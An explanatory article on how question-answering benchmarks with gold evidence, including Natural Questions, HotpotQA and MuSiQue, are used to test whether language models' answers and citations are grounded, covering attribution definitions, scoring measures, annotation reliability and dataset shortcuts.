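# Question-answering benchmarks with gold evidence as tests of grounding and citation quality: Natural Questions, HotpotQA, MuSiQue, StrategyQA, WebQSP and Mintaka

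## What is a grounded answer, and why test it with question-answering benchmarks?

A question-answering benchmark is a fixed set of questions with recorded answers that researchers use to score computer systems. Many benchmarks also include gold evidence, the passages, sentences or database facts that their makers recorded as supporting each correct answer. Large language models, which learn to produce text from very large collections of text, now often cite sources in their answers. Researchers use public benchmarks such as Natural Questions, HotpotQA, MuSiQue, StrategyQA, WebQSP and Mintaka to test whether these answers rest on evidence and whether the citations point to it.

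A model can answer correctly but cite a document that doesn't support the answer. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues give an example in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024). A model receives two documents and a question about the capital of Germany. Document 1 states that the capital is Berlin, and document 2 states that Berlin has the best nightlife. The model answers "Berlin" and cites document 2, which doesn't say that Berlin is the capital.

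### Four properties of an answer

People tend to use the word "grounded" for several distinct properties of an answer. In this example, the answer is correct, since Berlin is the capital. It is also supported, because document 1 contains the fact; grounding in this sense depends on the answer and the available sources, not on which source the model cites. The citation is incorrect, because document 2 does not support the statement. We cannot tell from the output whether the model used either document. It may have produced "Berlin" from parametric knowledge, which is what it can state from training without reading a source, and then picked a document containing a matching word. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization.

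If the cited sources support an answer, then the answer is supported, but these properties otherwise vary independently. A document containing a false claim can lead to a wrong answer with a correct citation. A model can also use a passage to compose its answer and cite it, even though the passage does not contain the statement. If the model in the example had cited document 1, its output would have been the same whether document 1 produced the answer or merely agreed with it. Wallat and colleagues therefore call a citation "faithful" only if the document was retrieved, supports the statement, and had a causal effect on it. In their experiment, up to 57% of citations were not faithful in this sense.

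### The "according to" test

"Support" needs a definition that different people can apply with the same result. Much later work starts from the one in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021), which defines when a statement is "attributable to identified sources". The system must point to some parts P of a body of sources, and the statement s must make sense on its own to a reader who knows when it was made. The statement is then attributable to P if a generic hearer would affirm "According to P, s" with a chosen level of confidence.

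Their example is about the Beatles guitarist George Harrison. "He was 25 years old" cannot be tested on its own because it doesn't identify "he" or the moment in question. The full statement is that Harrison was 25 when his album *Wonderwall Music* came out. A Wikipedia paragraph with his date of birth (25 February 1943) and the album's release date (November 1968) supports this, even though it doesn't state his age. This rewriting is easy with benchmark questions, since the question and answer together make up the statement. In *Attributed Question Answering*, Bohnet, Tran and colleagues (2022) combine the question of when the first dinosaurs lived with the answer "230 million years ago" to form a declarative sentence, then ask whether the source supports it.

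Because P may be several passages or part of a database, the definition fits all the kinds of gold evidence in the six benchmarks. It deliberately doesn't require a statement to be true. A statement copied from an unreliable page is attributable to that page, and Rashkin and colleagues leave the quality of sources to separate measures. A benchmark therefore has to supply both evidence and answers to test both attribution and correctness.

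The test is least certain when the hearer has to add knowledge or reasoning that the source doesn't supply. Rashkin and colleagues give the example of a source that lists running times of 178, 179 and 201 minutes for three films, and the statement that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy runs for 558 minutes. To affirm the statement, the hearer must add up the running times, know that these three films make up the trilogy, and assume that all the figures refer to the theatrical editions. Hearers may reach different verdicts because they know different things. The same difficulty arises with every benchmark whose answers are not stated explicitly in the evidence. StrategyQA is the clearest case, because its answers are only "yes" or "no".

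### Support and cause

*Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) gives separate names to two lines of research that both use the word "attribution". Corroborative attribution checks whether a source supports a statement. Support may require the same words, a valid paraphrase, or only that the statement follows from the source. Contributive attribution checks whether a source caused the model's output. In the paper's formal definition, the candidate sources are training documents, and the test is whether the output would have changed if the model had been trained without a given document. Suppose a model gives the diameter of the moon as 3,475 kilometers. If the model trained without the document would answer "at least 3,000 kilometers", the document contributed. If it would answer "3,475,000 meters", the document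 did not contribute by this measure, because the content is the same.

*Citation Failure in LLMs* (Buchmann and Gurevych, 2025) applies the causal notion to the text a model receives with the question. Researchers can remove a passage from this text and see whether the output changes. This version matters more for citations because they usually point to such text.

Worledge and colleagues point out that corroborative attribution does not depend on the model. If two models give the same answer, the same sources corroborate it. This makes gold evidence possible, because annotators could record what would support an answer years before the system that gave it existed. But evidence recorded in advance cannot show what caused a particular model to write a particular sentence, so agreement with gold evidence tests only corroboration.

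The same distinction applies to when a system adds its citations. A model can write the answer and citations together, or a second step can attach sources to a finished draft, typically by searching with the question and answer combined. Wallat and colleagues regard citations attached afterwards as unfaithful by design, because the system looks for sources after it has settled the answer. Such citations can still be correct. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compared four methods of each type. On ALCE, a benchmark made for citation, the advanced method that attached citations afterwards covered 75% of the expected citations, against 37% for its counterpart that wrote them with the answer. Seven of the eight methods ran on the same small model, with 8 billion parameters, so the size of that gap may not carry over to the much larger models now in use.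 Across both types, adding a search component improved results the most.

### Retrieval, hops and graphs

That search component performs retrieval. It selects passages from a large collection, such as Wikipedia, and gives them to the model along with the question. In other tests, the researchers supply the passages directly and include the gold evidence among them. In a closed-book test, the model gets no source text and can rely only on its parametric knowledge.

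Citing becomes harder when no single passage is enough to support the answer. Buchmann and Gurevych give the example of a question about the date of a coup in the capital of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. One document identifies Kinshasa as the capital, and another reports a coup in Kinshasa on 28 March 2004. Each lookup is a hop, and a question that needs two or more connected lookups is a multi-hop question. Kinshasa is the bridge entity, the answer to one hop that is needed for the next. If a model answers "28 March 2004" but cites only the report of the coup, the answer is right but the evidence is incomplete, because the reader still has to find out why Kinshasa is relevant. Buchmann and Gurevych call this citation failure. If the model answers "1960", they call it response failure, because the answer is wrong and no citation could fix it.

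Test designers usually mix the evidence with distractors, which are passages that resemble the evidence but aren't part of it. Without distractors, a model could cite correctly just by citing every passage it received. MuSiQue mixes two to four evidence paragraphs with 16 to 18 distractors.

The fact about Kinshasa could also come from a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as triples of subject, relation and object, such as (the Congo, capital, Kinshasa). Freebase and Wikidata are two large knowledge graphs. A path is a chain of triples that leads from an entity in the question to the answer. A query written in the formal language SPARQL retrieves answers from the graph.

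### Why researchers reuse question-answering benchmarks

*Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (2023) introduced ALCE as the first automatic benchmark for text with citations, but lists the absence of multi-hop reasoning among its limitations. Several question-answering benchmarks include multi-hop questions. They also have short answers, which are simpler to evaluate. A long reply has to be split into statements, and someone has to decide which of those need a source, whereas a short answer amounts to one statement. Bohnet and colleagues chose question answering for this reason, describing it as perhaps the simplest information-seeking application. They call it a "working hypothesis" that progress here will extend to dialogue and longer texts.

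Checking a short answer against a recorded one is easy, but it can mark a correct answer wrong. *ProvenAI* (2026) evaluated a citing system on 7,405 HotpotQA questions and found that the system cited the right documents substantially more often than it produced an answer matching the recorded string. The paper's suggested explanations include faulty arithmetic, but also paraphrases and differences in format, so some of the gap may come from the string comparison itself.

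The main advantage of these benchmarks is that the evidence was recorded before the model answered. Researchers can compare the cited passages with the recorded ones instead of using an entailment judge, a second model that decides whether a cited text supports a statement. Buchmann and Gurevych report that the accuracy of such judges can drop to about 50% in complex cases. Because the benchmarks also have checkable answers, Buchmann and Gurevych could score citations on only the questions a model answered correctly. On MuSiQue, this raised some models' citation scores by up to about 14 points, so wrong answers accounted for part of their low citation scores.

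Bohnet and colleagues raise a serious objection to relying on recorded evidence. Several paragraphs may support the same answer, but the Natural Questions annotators marked only one for each question, so a model that cites another good paragraph gets no credit. Bohnet and colleagues doubted that anyone could record enough of the acceptable pairs of answer and source, so they used human ratings as their final measure. The objection is strongest when a system may cite anything in Wikipedia, and much weaker when the model chooses among twenty supplied paragraphs whose roles are known.

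For multi-hop questions, the record often also includes the structure of the reasoning. *Evidence Interfaces Shape How Retrieval-Augmented Readers Use Support* (2026) uses HotpotQA and MuSiQue because their annotations give a chain of support rather than one isolated passage. Researchers can then see which link an incomplete citation leaves out.

Fixed questions also let researchers compare results. In *Evidence-Inference Reconstruction* (2026), Anthropic's model Haiku 4.5, asked directly, matched the recorded answer exactly on 45.0% of 1,000 HotpotQA questions and 31.5% of 1,000 MuSiQue questions. Its score for supporting citations was 68.8 out of 100 on HotpotQA and 48.8 on MuSiQue. Comparing results across papers is riskier because researchers divide the same evidence into different units. HotpotQA's makers marked individual sentences as evidence. *InteGround* (2025) keeps those sentences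 as its units, while *QueryFlow* (2026) targets the whole documents that contain them. A system that finds the right document but the wrong sentence would therefore succeed only by *QueryFlow*'s standard.

### The six benchmarks

Most of these benchmarks began as tests of answering or retrieval, and their evidence was collected for those purposes. For *Natural Questions*, Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues had annotators mark where a Wikipedia page answers a real search query. In *The Value of Semantic Parse Labeling for Knowledge Base Question Answering*, Yih, Richardson and colleagues (2016) wrote the database queries of WebQSP to show that systems learn more from such queries than from answers alone. Sen, Aji and Saffari (2022) designed *Mintaka* to have questions that were both complex and natural. HotpotQA comes closest to an exception, because it was also meant to get systems to explain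 their answers.

| Benchmark | Where the questions came from | Form of the answer | Form of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Real queries to Google's search engine | One or more entities, if the page gives them | Usually one paragraph of a Wikipedia page |
| HotpotQA | Crowd workers who saw two preselected Wikipedia passages | A short phrase, or yes or no | Sentences within the passages |
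| MuSiQue | Existing single-hop questions, joined together | A short phrase | A chain of two to four paragraphs |
| StrategyQA | Crowd workers | Yes or no | Paragraphs attached to reasoning steps |
| WebQSP | Real questions from web users | One or more entities or values in Freebase | A SPARQL query |
| Mintaka | Crowd workers, free to use any source | Mostly an entity; otherwise yes or no, a number or a date | Linked Wikidata entities, with no path |

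Mintaka supplies no evidence path. Sen and colleagues collected questions and answers and had workers link their entities to Wikidata, but they state that they do not know the correct query path. The links identify the people, films or countries involved, but not the facts that connect them. A researcher can check a model's answer against Mintaka, but has to reconstruct the evidence before scoring a citation.

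The table also shows a trade-off between realism and control. The questions that real people typed, in Natural Questions and WebQSP, mostly need a single fact. HotpotQA and MuSiQue contain elaborate chains because people deliberately chose passages or joined questions to create them. Mintaka's writers produced complex questions without being steered toward particular facts, but it is the only one of the six benchmarks without recorded support for its answers.

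### Many measures, little agreement

Even with shared benchmarks, researchers rarely measure the same thing. In *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, Schreieder, Schopf and Färber screened 805 papers and analyzed the 134 that dealt with generating text from evidence. They counted 300 different metrics and 231 datasets in those 134, but only two evaluation frameworks and two benchmarks were often reused. The terms also vary, although the work has much the same aim. About 75% of the papers use "citation", 62% "attribution" and 13% "quotation", and some use more than one.

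Schreieder and colleagues propose always scoring the correctness of the answer, scoring citations against annotated evidence where it exists, and otherwise checking whether the retrieved sources support the text. All six benchmarks except Mintaka allow a direct comparison with gold evidence. Of the surveyed papers, however, 33 used entailment judges to score citation precision, while only six compared citations with a gold standard. The literature search ended in February 2025, so these counts exclude later work.

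The names and definitions of citation measures don't always make clear whether they count the same thing. *ProvenAI* reports averages for three citation measures on HotpotQA, and all three are 0.7155, which suggests they measure the same quantity under different names. Saxena and colleagues define citation recall as the share of the true citations that a system retrieves, and coverage as the share of the true citations present in its response. These sound like the same measure, but the results show that they differ. On FEVER, a set of claims for fact-checking, the methods that cite while writing reached 94% on the harmonic mean of precision and recall, with 27% coverage. A harmonic mean of 94% requires recall of at least 88%, so recall and coverage cannot be counting the same thing.

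## What counts as evidence in Natural Questions?

Google built Natural Questions, released in 2019, from questions that people had typed into its search engine. Kwiatkowski and colleagues took queries of at least eight words that several people had entered within a short period. They filtered these with simple patterns, such as an opening "who", "when" or "where", and kept a question if a Wikipedia page was among Google's top five results. Each question and its page then went to one of about 50 annotators, who spent an average of 80 seconds on the pair.

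The annotator first judged the question without seeing the page, and rejected it if it was ambiguous or incomprehensible, asked for an opinion, or rested on a false assumption. If the question passed, the annotator looked for a long answer, which is the earliest paragraph, table or list on the page from which a reader could completely infer the answer. The annotator then marked a short answer within it where possible, usually one or more entities, occasionally "yes" or "no". For the question "what color was john wilkes booth's hair", the long answer is a paragraph on the actor's looks and talents, and the short answer is "jet-black". The question of why Queen Elizabeth signed her name "Elizabeth R" has a long answer about royal signatures but no short one.

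The long answer is the gold evidence, and it has to be sufficient on its own. If the information was spread over several paragraphs, annotators marked the page as having no answer. The benchmark therefore tests whether a system can find and cite one passage, never whether it can combine two. (MuSiQue's makers later joined some of these questions into longer chains.)

Natural Questions has 307,373 training examples with one annotation each, plus 7,830 development and 7,842 test examples with five annotations each. In the training data, annotators rejected 14% of the questions and found no answer on the page for another 37%, so about half the examples have no gold evidence. Another 13% have only a long answer, 35% have both a long and a short answer, and 1% have a yes-or-no answer. Among the long answers, 73% are paragraphs and 19% are tables. The questions without an answer help test grounding,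 because a system should decline to answer them from the page it has.

### How reliable is the marked evidence?

Four experts who had written the annotation guidelines checked a sample of 139 long answers, then a sample of short answers. They judged 59% of the long answers clearly correct, 31% correct but debatable, and 10% wrong. The shares for short answers were 51%, 33% and 16%. Kwiatkowski and colleagues count the debatable answers as correct, which gives a precision of 90% for long answers and 84% for short ones. With samples this small, either figure could be off by several percentage points.

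In the debatable cases, a reader may have to add assumptions to the evidence. One question asks who first saw Earth from space, and the marked paragraph describes Yuri Gagarin as the first human in outer space. The experts called this debatable, partly because the paragraph doesn't establish that his spacecraft had a window. Someone applying the "according to" test would have to decide whether to assume it did.

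Precision also does not measure what the annotators missed, so Kwiatkowski and colleagues collected 25 annotations per example on a small set. The most popular long answer for each question accounted for 83% of the long answers marked. In the most extreme case, a question about the filament of a light bulb, annotators marked seven different passages, all of which discuss tungsten. Short answers varied more. Annotators gave 11 distinct, correct answers to a question about where blood goes after it leaves the right ventricle, from "lungs" to a phrase naming the valve and arteries on the way.

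The official scoring rule allows for disagreement among annotators. If at least two of the five annotators marked a long answer, the system must return one of the marked passages; otherwise it must return nothing. Measured by the harmonic mean of precision and recall, a single human annotator scored 73.4 out of 100 on long answers and 57.5 on short ones. Pooling the labels of 20 annotators raised these scores to 87.2 and 75.7. A system that scores 75 on long answers therefore slightly outperforms a single trained annotator.

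### What the open-domain version leaves out

Many researchers use a reduced version, often called NQ-open, which keeps the questions and short answers but drops the page. It goes back to *Latent Retrieval for Weakly Supervised Open Domain Question Answering* (Lee, Chang and Toutanova, 2019), which trained a system on only question-answer pairs to search all of Wikipedia. Without the page, the task is closer to what a search assistant does, and it can also be used for closed-book tests. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (2020) left out the long answers and the "unanswerable" label because a model can hardly predict either without seeing the page.

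Scoring citations on NQ-open requires restoring the evidence passages that the dataset leaves out. *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (2020) split a 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million blocks of 100 words and looked for the block that matched each marked passage. It discarded questions for which the match failed because the page had changed or the processing differed. This reduced the training set by about a quarter, from 79,168 questions to 58,880.

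However, matching recovers only the passage that an annotator happened to mark. *KILT* (2020), a collection of knowledge-intensive tasks tied to one copy of Wikipedia, added passages marked by paid crowd workers. Bohnet and colleagues report that this raised the average for Natural Questions from 1 passage per answer to 1.57, which is still few, since many pages may repeat the same fact.

*Language Model Re-rankers are Fooled by Lexical Similarities* (2025) uses a method that takes less work. Annotators had to choose the earliest sufficient passage, so nothing before it on the page should answer the question. The researchers therefore kept only the passages up to and including the marked one, an average of 16 per question. This removes most of the unmarked evidence within a page, but it doesn't help when a system searches all of Wikipedia.

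### Questions with more than one right answer

The original annotators were supposed to reject ambiguous questions before seeing the page, but Min, Michael and colleagues (2020) found in *AmbigQA* that the ambiguity often becomes apparent only after some reading. "When did harry potter and the sorcerer's stone movie come out?" seems clear until one reads on Wikipedia that the film premiered in London on 4 November 2001 and was released in British cinemas on 16 November. A system that answers with one date and cites a passage supporting it can still be marked wrong if the benchmark has the other.

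Min and colleagues had crowd workers search Wikipedia for every plausible answer to 14,042 questions from NQ-open, and rewrite the question to fit each answer. More than half of the development and test questions had several plausible answers. Some answers depend on which event the question refers to, and others on which person. For example, two American football players are called Clay Matthews, and they have different career totals. The new lists of answers are also incomplete. Before a further round of checking, the answers found by different workers scored only 60.8 out of 100 for agreement.

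A list of answers also doesn't show why there are several. *ASQA* (Stelmakh, Luan and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of who ruled France in 1830. France had two rulers that year because of a revolution, which a reader might not learn from the two names alone. ASQA therefore pairs 6,316 of the ambiguous questions with explanations averaging about 65 words. Each explanation has to include all the short answers and show how they are related. Writers had to supply a Wikipedia passage for each piece of information they added. In the explanations, 92% of the words also occur in the supporting text, although shared words alone don't prove support.

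ASQA turned a set of short-answer questions into a test of long-form answers with several statements to cite, and the ALCE benchmark later adopted it. Longer answers leave more room for unsupported material. *Groundedness in Retrieval-augmented Long-form Generation* (Stolfo, 2024) tested four model families on three long-form question-answering datasets and checked each sentence against the retrieved documents and the models' training data. Neither source supported a significant share of the sentences, including some that contained the correct answer.

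A question can have several correct answers without being ambiguous. A question about the members of the Beatles, for example, has four correct answers but only one meaning. *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (2026) introduces a benchmark, built partly from the AmbigQA data, that separates such questions from those with incompatible interpretations. The distinction affects how to judge a citation. "Ringo Starr", with a good source, is an incomplete answer to the Beatles question, whereas a single date for the Harry Potter film may fully answer one reading of the question but not the one the user meant.

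### GopherCite

Two experiments from 2022 used these questions to measure citations directly, with human raters. The earlier one, *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz et al., 2022), presented GopherCite, a system built on a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters. GopherCite sent the question to Google Search and wrote up to 64 candidate answers, each with a word-for-word quote from a retrieved page. A second model, trained on people's choices between pairs of answers, picked the best candidate. Raters judged whether the answer was a plausible reply and whether the quote was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true.

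On a subset of Natural Questions, 80% of GopherCite's answers passed both tests. When the system declined to answer the roughly 30% of questions on which its candidates scored lowest, more than 90% of the remaining answers passed. Raters applied the same tests to the benchmark's own short answers and marked passages, and 83.5% of these pairs passed, so a system that reproduced the gold evidence perfectly would not have scored 100%. The subset had only 115 questions, so the gap between GopherCite and the gold evidence amounts to four questions.

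Some of the questions were easy to support, since 19% still passed when the recorded answer was paired with only the first sentence of the Wikipedia page.

Bohnet and colleagues criticize how the subset was formed. Menick and colleagues began with 307 questions that had no overlap with the training set, but raters could skip questions, and only 115 had a rating for every system. The paper says little about why raters skipped the others. If they tended to skip questions that were hard to judge, 80% is too high an estimate for the full 307. Comparisons between systems are more reliable, because all were rated on the same 115 questions.

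### Attributed QA

Bohnet and colleagues then compared a wide range of systems on NQ-open. Each had to return a short answer and one Wikipedia paragraph, and five raters per question judged, by majority, whether the paragraph supported the answer. They rated the main systems on 1,000 randomly chosen questions. The best system of each design gave these results:

| Design | Answer matches the recorded one | Paragraph supports the answer |
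|---|---|---|
| Search first, then answer from the top passage | 41.1% | 65.5% |
| Answer from memory, then search for support | 49.5% | 55.6% |
| Produce both the answer and a page address from memory, then pick a paragraph | 50.1% | 46.0% |

The systems with the best-supported answers differed from those that most often matched the recorded answer. The system that searched first had the best support, although its model had 3 billion parameters and the other two systems used one with 540 billion. It needed the full Natural Questions training set, so this doesn't show that a small model would do as well on unfamiliar kinds of questions.

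When the search-first system read 50 passages and always cited the top one, 53.3% of its answers matched the record, but the citation supported only 51.0%. When it read only the top passage, matching was 41.1% and support was 65.5%, as shown in the table. Reading more passages improved the answers, but they then often came from a passage other than the one cited. When the system read all 50 and cited a passage containing its answer, support rose to 63.3% with no loss in matching. Most of the apparent conflict between good answers and good citations therefore came from citing the wrong passage.

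Across all the systems, matching against the recorded answers had a correlation of only 0.45 with human-rated support, compared with 0.96 for an automatic entailment measure. Some of the mismatches are clearly due to faults in the recorded answers. For the voice of Marge Simpson, "Julie Kavner" did not match "Julie Deborah Kavner". Another system answered that the tea in the Boston Tea Party came from China and cited a paragraph saying so, but the recorded answers were England and the East India Company.

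### Answers that age

Other recorded answers were once correct but are now out of date. When asked when Clemson last won the national championship in college football, a system answered 2018, not the recorded 2016, and cited a supporting paragraph from a 2021 copy of Wikipedia.

Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, estimated how many gold answers are outdated. A language model classified 10.19% of the 7,830 development questions as having answers that can change. Web searches in July 2025 found a different answer for 24.19% of those, or about 2.5% of the whole set. This estimate is rough. When people checked a sample of the web answers, about one in ten was inaccurate, and a wrong web answer can make a correct label look outdated. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, supposedly gave the current answer but was marked wrong on 24.06% of the changeable questions. That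 is odd because it would mean the model gave the current answer to almost every question whose answer had changed, but to only 37% of the changeable questions overall.

Outdated answers in a benchmark matter most when a system can search newer text than the annotators saw. If researchers supply the original page, it still supports the old answer. Jiang and colleagues found that models shifted toward outdated answers when given the passages that accompany BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. They treat this as a problem, which it is in a test of current knowledge, but in a test of grounding the model should follow the passage.

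Labels can also be wrong from the start. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) reports label errors in fifteen benchmarks, and its reading-comprehension examples come from HotpotQA, SQuAD2.0 and DROP. For Natural Questions, the most direct figures come from the original experts, who judged 10% of long answers and 16% of short answers wrong. GopherCite's raters rejected a similar share of gold pairs, 16.5%, but they applied a different standard to a small subset.

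### Answering from memory

*Unsupervised Natural Question Answering with a Small Model* (2019) reports that the language model GPT-2 answered 4.1% of the questions correctly without a source. Ma and Hewitt's *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports 57.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and 58.1% when it was instructed to think step by step. Some of the rise comes from the change in scoring. GPT-2 had to match the recorded answer exactly, whereas Ma and Hewitt had another model extract the answer and then checked whether it contained a recorded one. Switching from exact matching to this method raised the score of GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller OpenAI model, from 6.0% to 30.7%.

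Even 57% probably understates what GPT-5.2 can answer. It scored 90.8% by the same method on TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions. Natural Questions may ask about more obscure facts, but its ambiguous questions and outdated answers also lower scores. Min and colleagues found that human annotations of the NQ-open test set agreed with one another only 49.2% of the time.

A strong model can produce the recorded answer to more than half of the questions without reading anything. For those questions, a correct answer with a correct citation is weak evidence that the model used the source. Sources still help smaller models. *NanoKnow* (2026) tested small nanochat models, whose training data is searchable. On Natural Questions, a passage containing the answer multiplied accuracy by 2.4 for the smallest size and 1.9 for the largest. Even with a passage, the models did better on questions whose answers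 appeared in their training data. Those questions may also concern better-known and easier facts, so memory may not explain the whole difference. A closed-book run of the same model on the same questions would at least identify the ones it can answer without the passage.

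## What counts as evidence in HotpotQA, and do its questions need all of it?

Natural Questions annotators looked for one paragraph that was enough to answer the question, but Yang, Qi and colleagues wanted the questions in HotpotQA (2018) to need more than one. They showed crowd workers two Wikipedia paragraphs and asked for a question that needed both.

Two random paragraphs rarely have enough in common to support a question that needs both, so Yang and colleagues used Wikipedia's links. They took the first paragraph of every article and recorded which other articles it linked to. If the paragraph on the band Radiohead links to Thom Yorke, a worker can ask when the singer and songwriter of Radiohead was born, with Thom Yorke as the bridge entity. Some links make poor pairs because the articles share little, as when an article links to a country. Yang and colleagues therefore allowed only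 bridge entities from categories they had checked by hand.

About three in four pairs came from such links and led to bridge questions. The rest led to comparison questions, for which workers saw two entities from the same list and wrote a question comparing them, such as which of two basketball players had played for more teams. Some comparison questions have a yes-or-no answer. Yang and colleagues included these because a question like "Is Iron Maiden or AC/DC from the UK?" can be answered from just one of the two articles, while asking whether the bands are from the same country requires both.

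After writing a question, the worker marked the sentences that determine the answer, and these supporting sentences are the gold evidence. One question asks for the earlier band of a Mother Love Bone musician who died shortly before the band's album "Apple" came out. The answer is Malfunkshun, and the evidence is five of the eight sentences in the two paragraphs.

### Settings and sizes

HotpotQA has 112,779 questions: 90,564 for training, 7,405 for development and two test sets of 7,405 each. Yang and colleagues put the easier questions into the training set, including 18,089 from workers whose questions mostly needed only one paragraph and 56,814 that their own model had answered correctly and with confidence. The test sets are not public, as *F1 is Not Enough! Models and Evaluation Towards User-Centered Explainable Question Answering* (2020) notes, so researchers who need to see the paragraphs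 usually work with the development questions.

In the distractor setting, the system receives the two paragraphs the worker saw and eight distractors that a search engine found by matching words in the question. In the full-Wikipedia setting, the system has to search the first paragraphs of more than five million articles. Scores drop most on bridge questions, because the question doesn't name the bridge entity. The answer score of Yang and colleagues' model fell from 59.1 to 30.4 out of 100 on bridge questions, but only from 55.1 to 50.7 on comparison questions, which usually name both entities.

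### The joint score

HotpotQA scores the answer and the evidence separately, then combines them. For the answer, precision is the share of the system's words that occur in the recorded answer, and recall is the share of the recorded words that the system gave. For the evidence, the units are sentences instead of words. The harmonic mean of precision and recall is called F1. The joint score multiplies the two precisions and the two recalls before taking this mean:

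- joint precision = answer precision × evidence precision
- joint recall = answer recall × evidence recall
- joint F1 = 2 × joint precision × joint recall ÷ (joint precision + joint recall)

Suppose a system answers the question about Mother Love Bone with "band Malfunkshun" and marks four sentences as evidence, three of which are among the five recorded ones. One of its two answer words is right, so answer precision is 0.5 and answer recall is 1. Evidence precision is 0.75 and evidence recall is 0.6. The answer and the evidence each have an F1 of 0.67, but joint precision is 0.375 and joint recall is 0.6, which gives a joint F1 of 0.46. An exact answer would raise the joint F1 to 0.67, the same as the evidence F1. An answer that shared no words with the recorded one would reduce it to zero, even with perfect evidence.

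People don't reach 100 on joint F1 either. Yang and colleagues had at least three more workers answer each of 1,000 questions, then compared the original worker's response with the closest of the new ones. The average score was 82.6, and the answer and the full set of sentences both matched exactly in only 52.3% of cases. Workers agreed less about the sentences than about the answers. A system can therefore lose points for a sensible choice of sentences, and some researchers score whole paragraphs instead.

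### Can one paragraph be enough?

Yang and colleagues read 100 of the development and test questions and estimated that about 6% could be answered from just one of the two paragraphs. Later estimates are much higher.

One HotpotQA question asks about the famous satirical novel by the author of *Armageddon in Retrospect*. The reader is supposed to identify the author as Kurt Vonnegut, then find his novel. But Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021), in *MuSiQue*, point out that the question's ten paragraphs mention only one person best known for a satirical novel. A system can pick out that novel without knowing who wrote *Armageddon in Retrospect*.

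Chen and Durrett (2019), in *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning*, tested how common this is with models that had to pick the sentence containing the answer. The models scored each sentence without seeing the others, so they could not combine information across sentences. The better of the two models picked correctly for 57.2% of the questions, compared with 5.4% for a random choice. One question, for example, is where a hotel company connected with the Oberoi family has its head office. The sentence with the answer says that the Oberoi Group "is a hotel company with its head office in Delhi", which shares so many words with the question that a model can find it without learning how the family and the group are related. The 57.2% probably somewhat overestimates how many questions need only one sentence, because a sentence may contain several plausible answers, and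 the models did not have to choose among them.

Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, required their system to produce an answer. The system, based on Google's language model BERT, read each of the ten paragraphs separately. For each paragraph, it produced an answer and a score for how likely the paragraph was to contain no answer, then returned the answer from the paragraph with the lowest score. It reached an F1 of 67.1, compared with 69.8 for the best system on the public leaderboard at the time, which could read across paragraphs.

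Min and colleagues then gave 200 bridge questions to graduate students in language processing. Students who saw all ten paragraphs scored 87.4. Other students, who saw nine because one of the two gold paragraphs was missing, still scored 82.1. To find out why, the researchers sorted 100 bridge questions by what made them answerable:

| What a reader needs | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Both paragraphs | 27% | The city of the university where Ralph Hefferline was a psychology professor |
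| One paragraph, because the distractors are weak | 35% | The government position held by the actress who played Corliss Archer in *Kiss and Tell* |
| One paragraph, because part of the question is redundant | 26% | The founder of Kaiser Ventures, also described as the father of modern American shipbuilding |
| One paragraph, because the question has only one step | 8% | The release date of Poison's "Shut Up, Make Love" |

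The remaining 4% had wrong or ambiguous answers. Weak distractors explain much of the gap from the original estimate of 6%. For example, only one actress in the ten paragraphs held a government position, but Wikipedia has many, so that question would need both paragraphs in a full search. Even without the questions that had weak distractors, one paragraph was enough for 34% of the bridge questions. Both estimates are based on about 100 questions, and the original sample also included comparison questions.

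Comparison questions are more likely to need more than one paragraph. Min and colleagues used rules to sort them and found that 17% needed only one. On most of the others, their single-paragraph system did little better than chance.

Min and colleagues tried better distractors as a remedy, with limited success. They replaced the original distractors with paragraphs that their system had mistaken for evidence, and its score dropped from 67.1 to 46.8. After they retrained it on similar distractors, its score recovered to 60.1.

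### Disconnected reasoning

These experiments show that a system can do well on HotpotQA without combining paragraphs, but not whether an ordinary system, which sees all the paragraphs at once, works this way. *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) tries to measure this. It uses the term "disconnected reasoning" for cases where a model reaches the right output by handling parts of the evidence separately, without using one part to select or interpret another.

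Their example question asks which country became independent in the year the Cold War began. A model that connects the evidence finds the year, 1947, and then looks for a country that became independent that year. But a model can also reach the answer, India, by looking for any sentence about a country's independence. If it also has to supply evidence, it can add the only sentence that mentions the Cold War. The answer and both pieces of evidence are then correct, even though the model never compared the dates.

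In this test, the model answers each question twice, once without the first gold paragraph and once without the second, so it never sees the two together. The combined output consists of the answer the model is more confident about and all the evidence it marked in either run. If that output is correct, the model could have produced it by disconnected reasoning.

XLNet, a language model from 2019, had an answer F1 of 71.9 on the ordinary questions, and disconnected reasoning could account for all but 17.5 points of this. The much simpler model that Yang and colleagues built had about as many points that disconnected reasoning could not account for, so nearly all of XLNet's improvement over it could have come from better disconnected reasoning.

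The evidence was just as easy to find separately. When Trivedi and colleagues trained XLNet on the reduced sets of paragraphs, its pooled evidence had an F1 of 91.2 for paragraphs and 75.7 for sentences. In their 2021 paper, they hid the question from a model, and it still identified the gold paragraphs with an F1 of 67.6. A system can therefore get a respectable evidence score on HotpotQA without seeing the question, probably because the two gold paragraphs are about linked or similar topics, whereas the distractors were chosen only for sharing words with the question.

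The test has two weaknesses. A model may connect the paragraphs when it sees both and use a shortcut only when one is missing. It may also remember the missing fact from training and connect it with the remaining evidence, which Trivedi and colleagues acknowledge their test unfairly penalizes.

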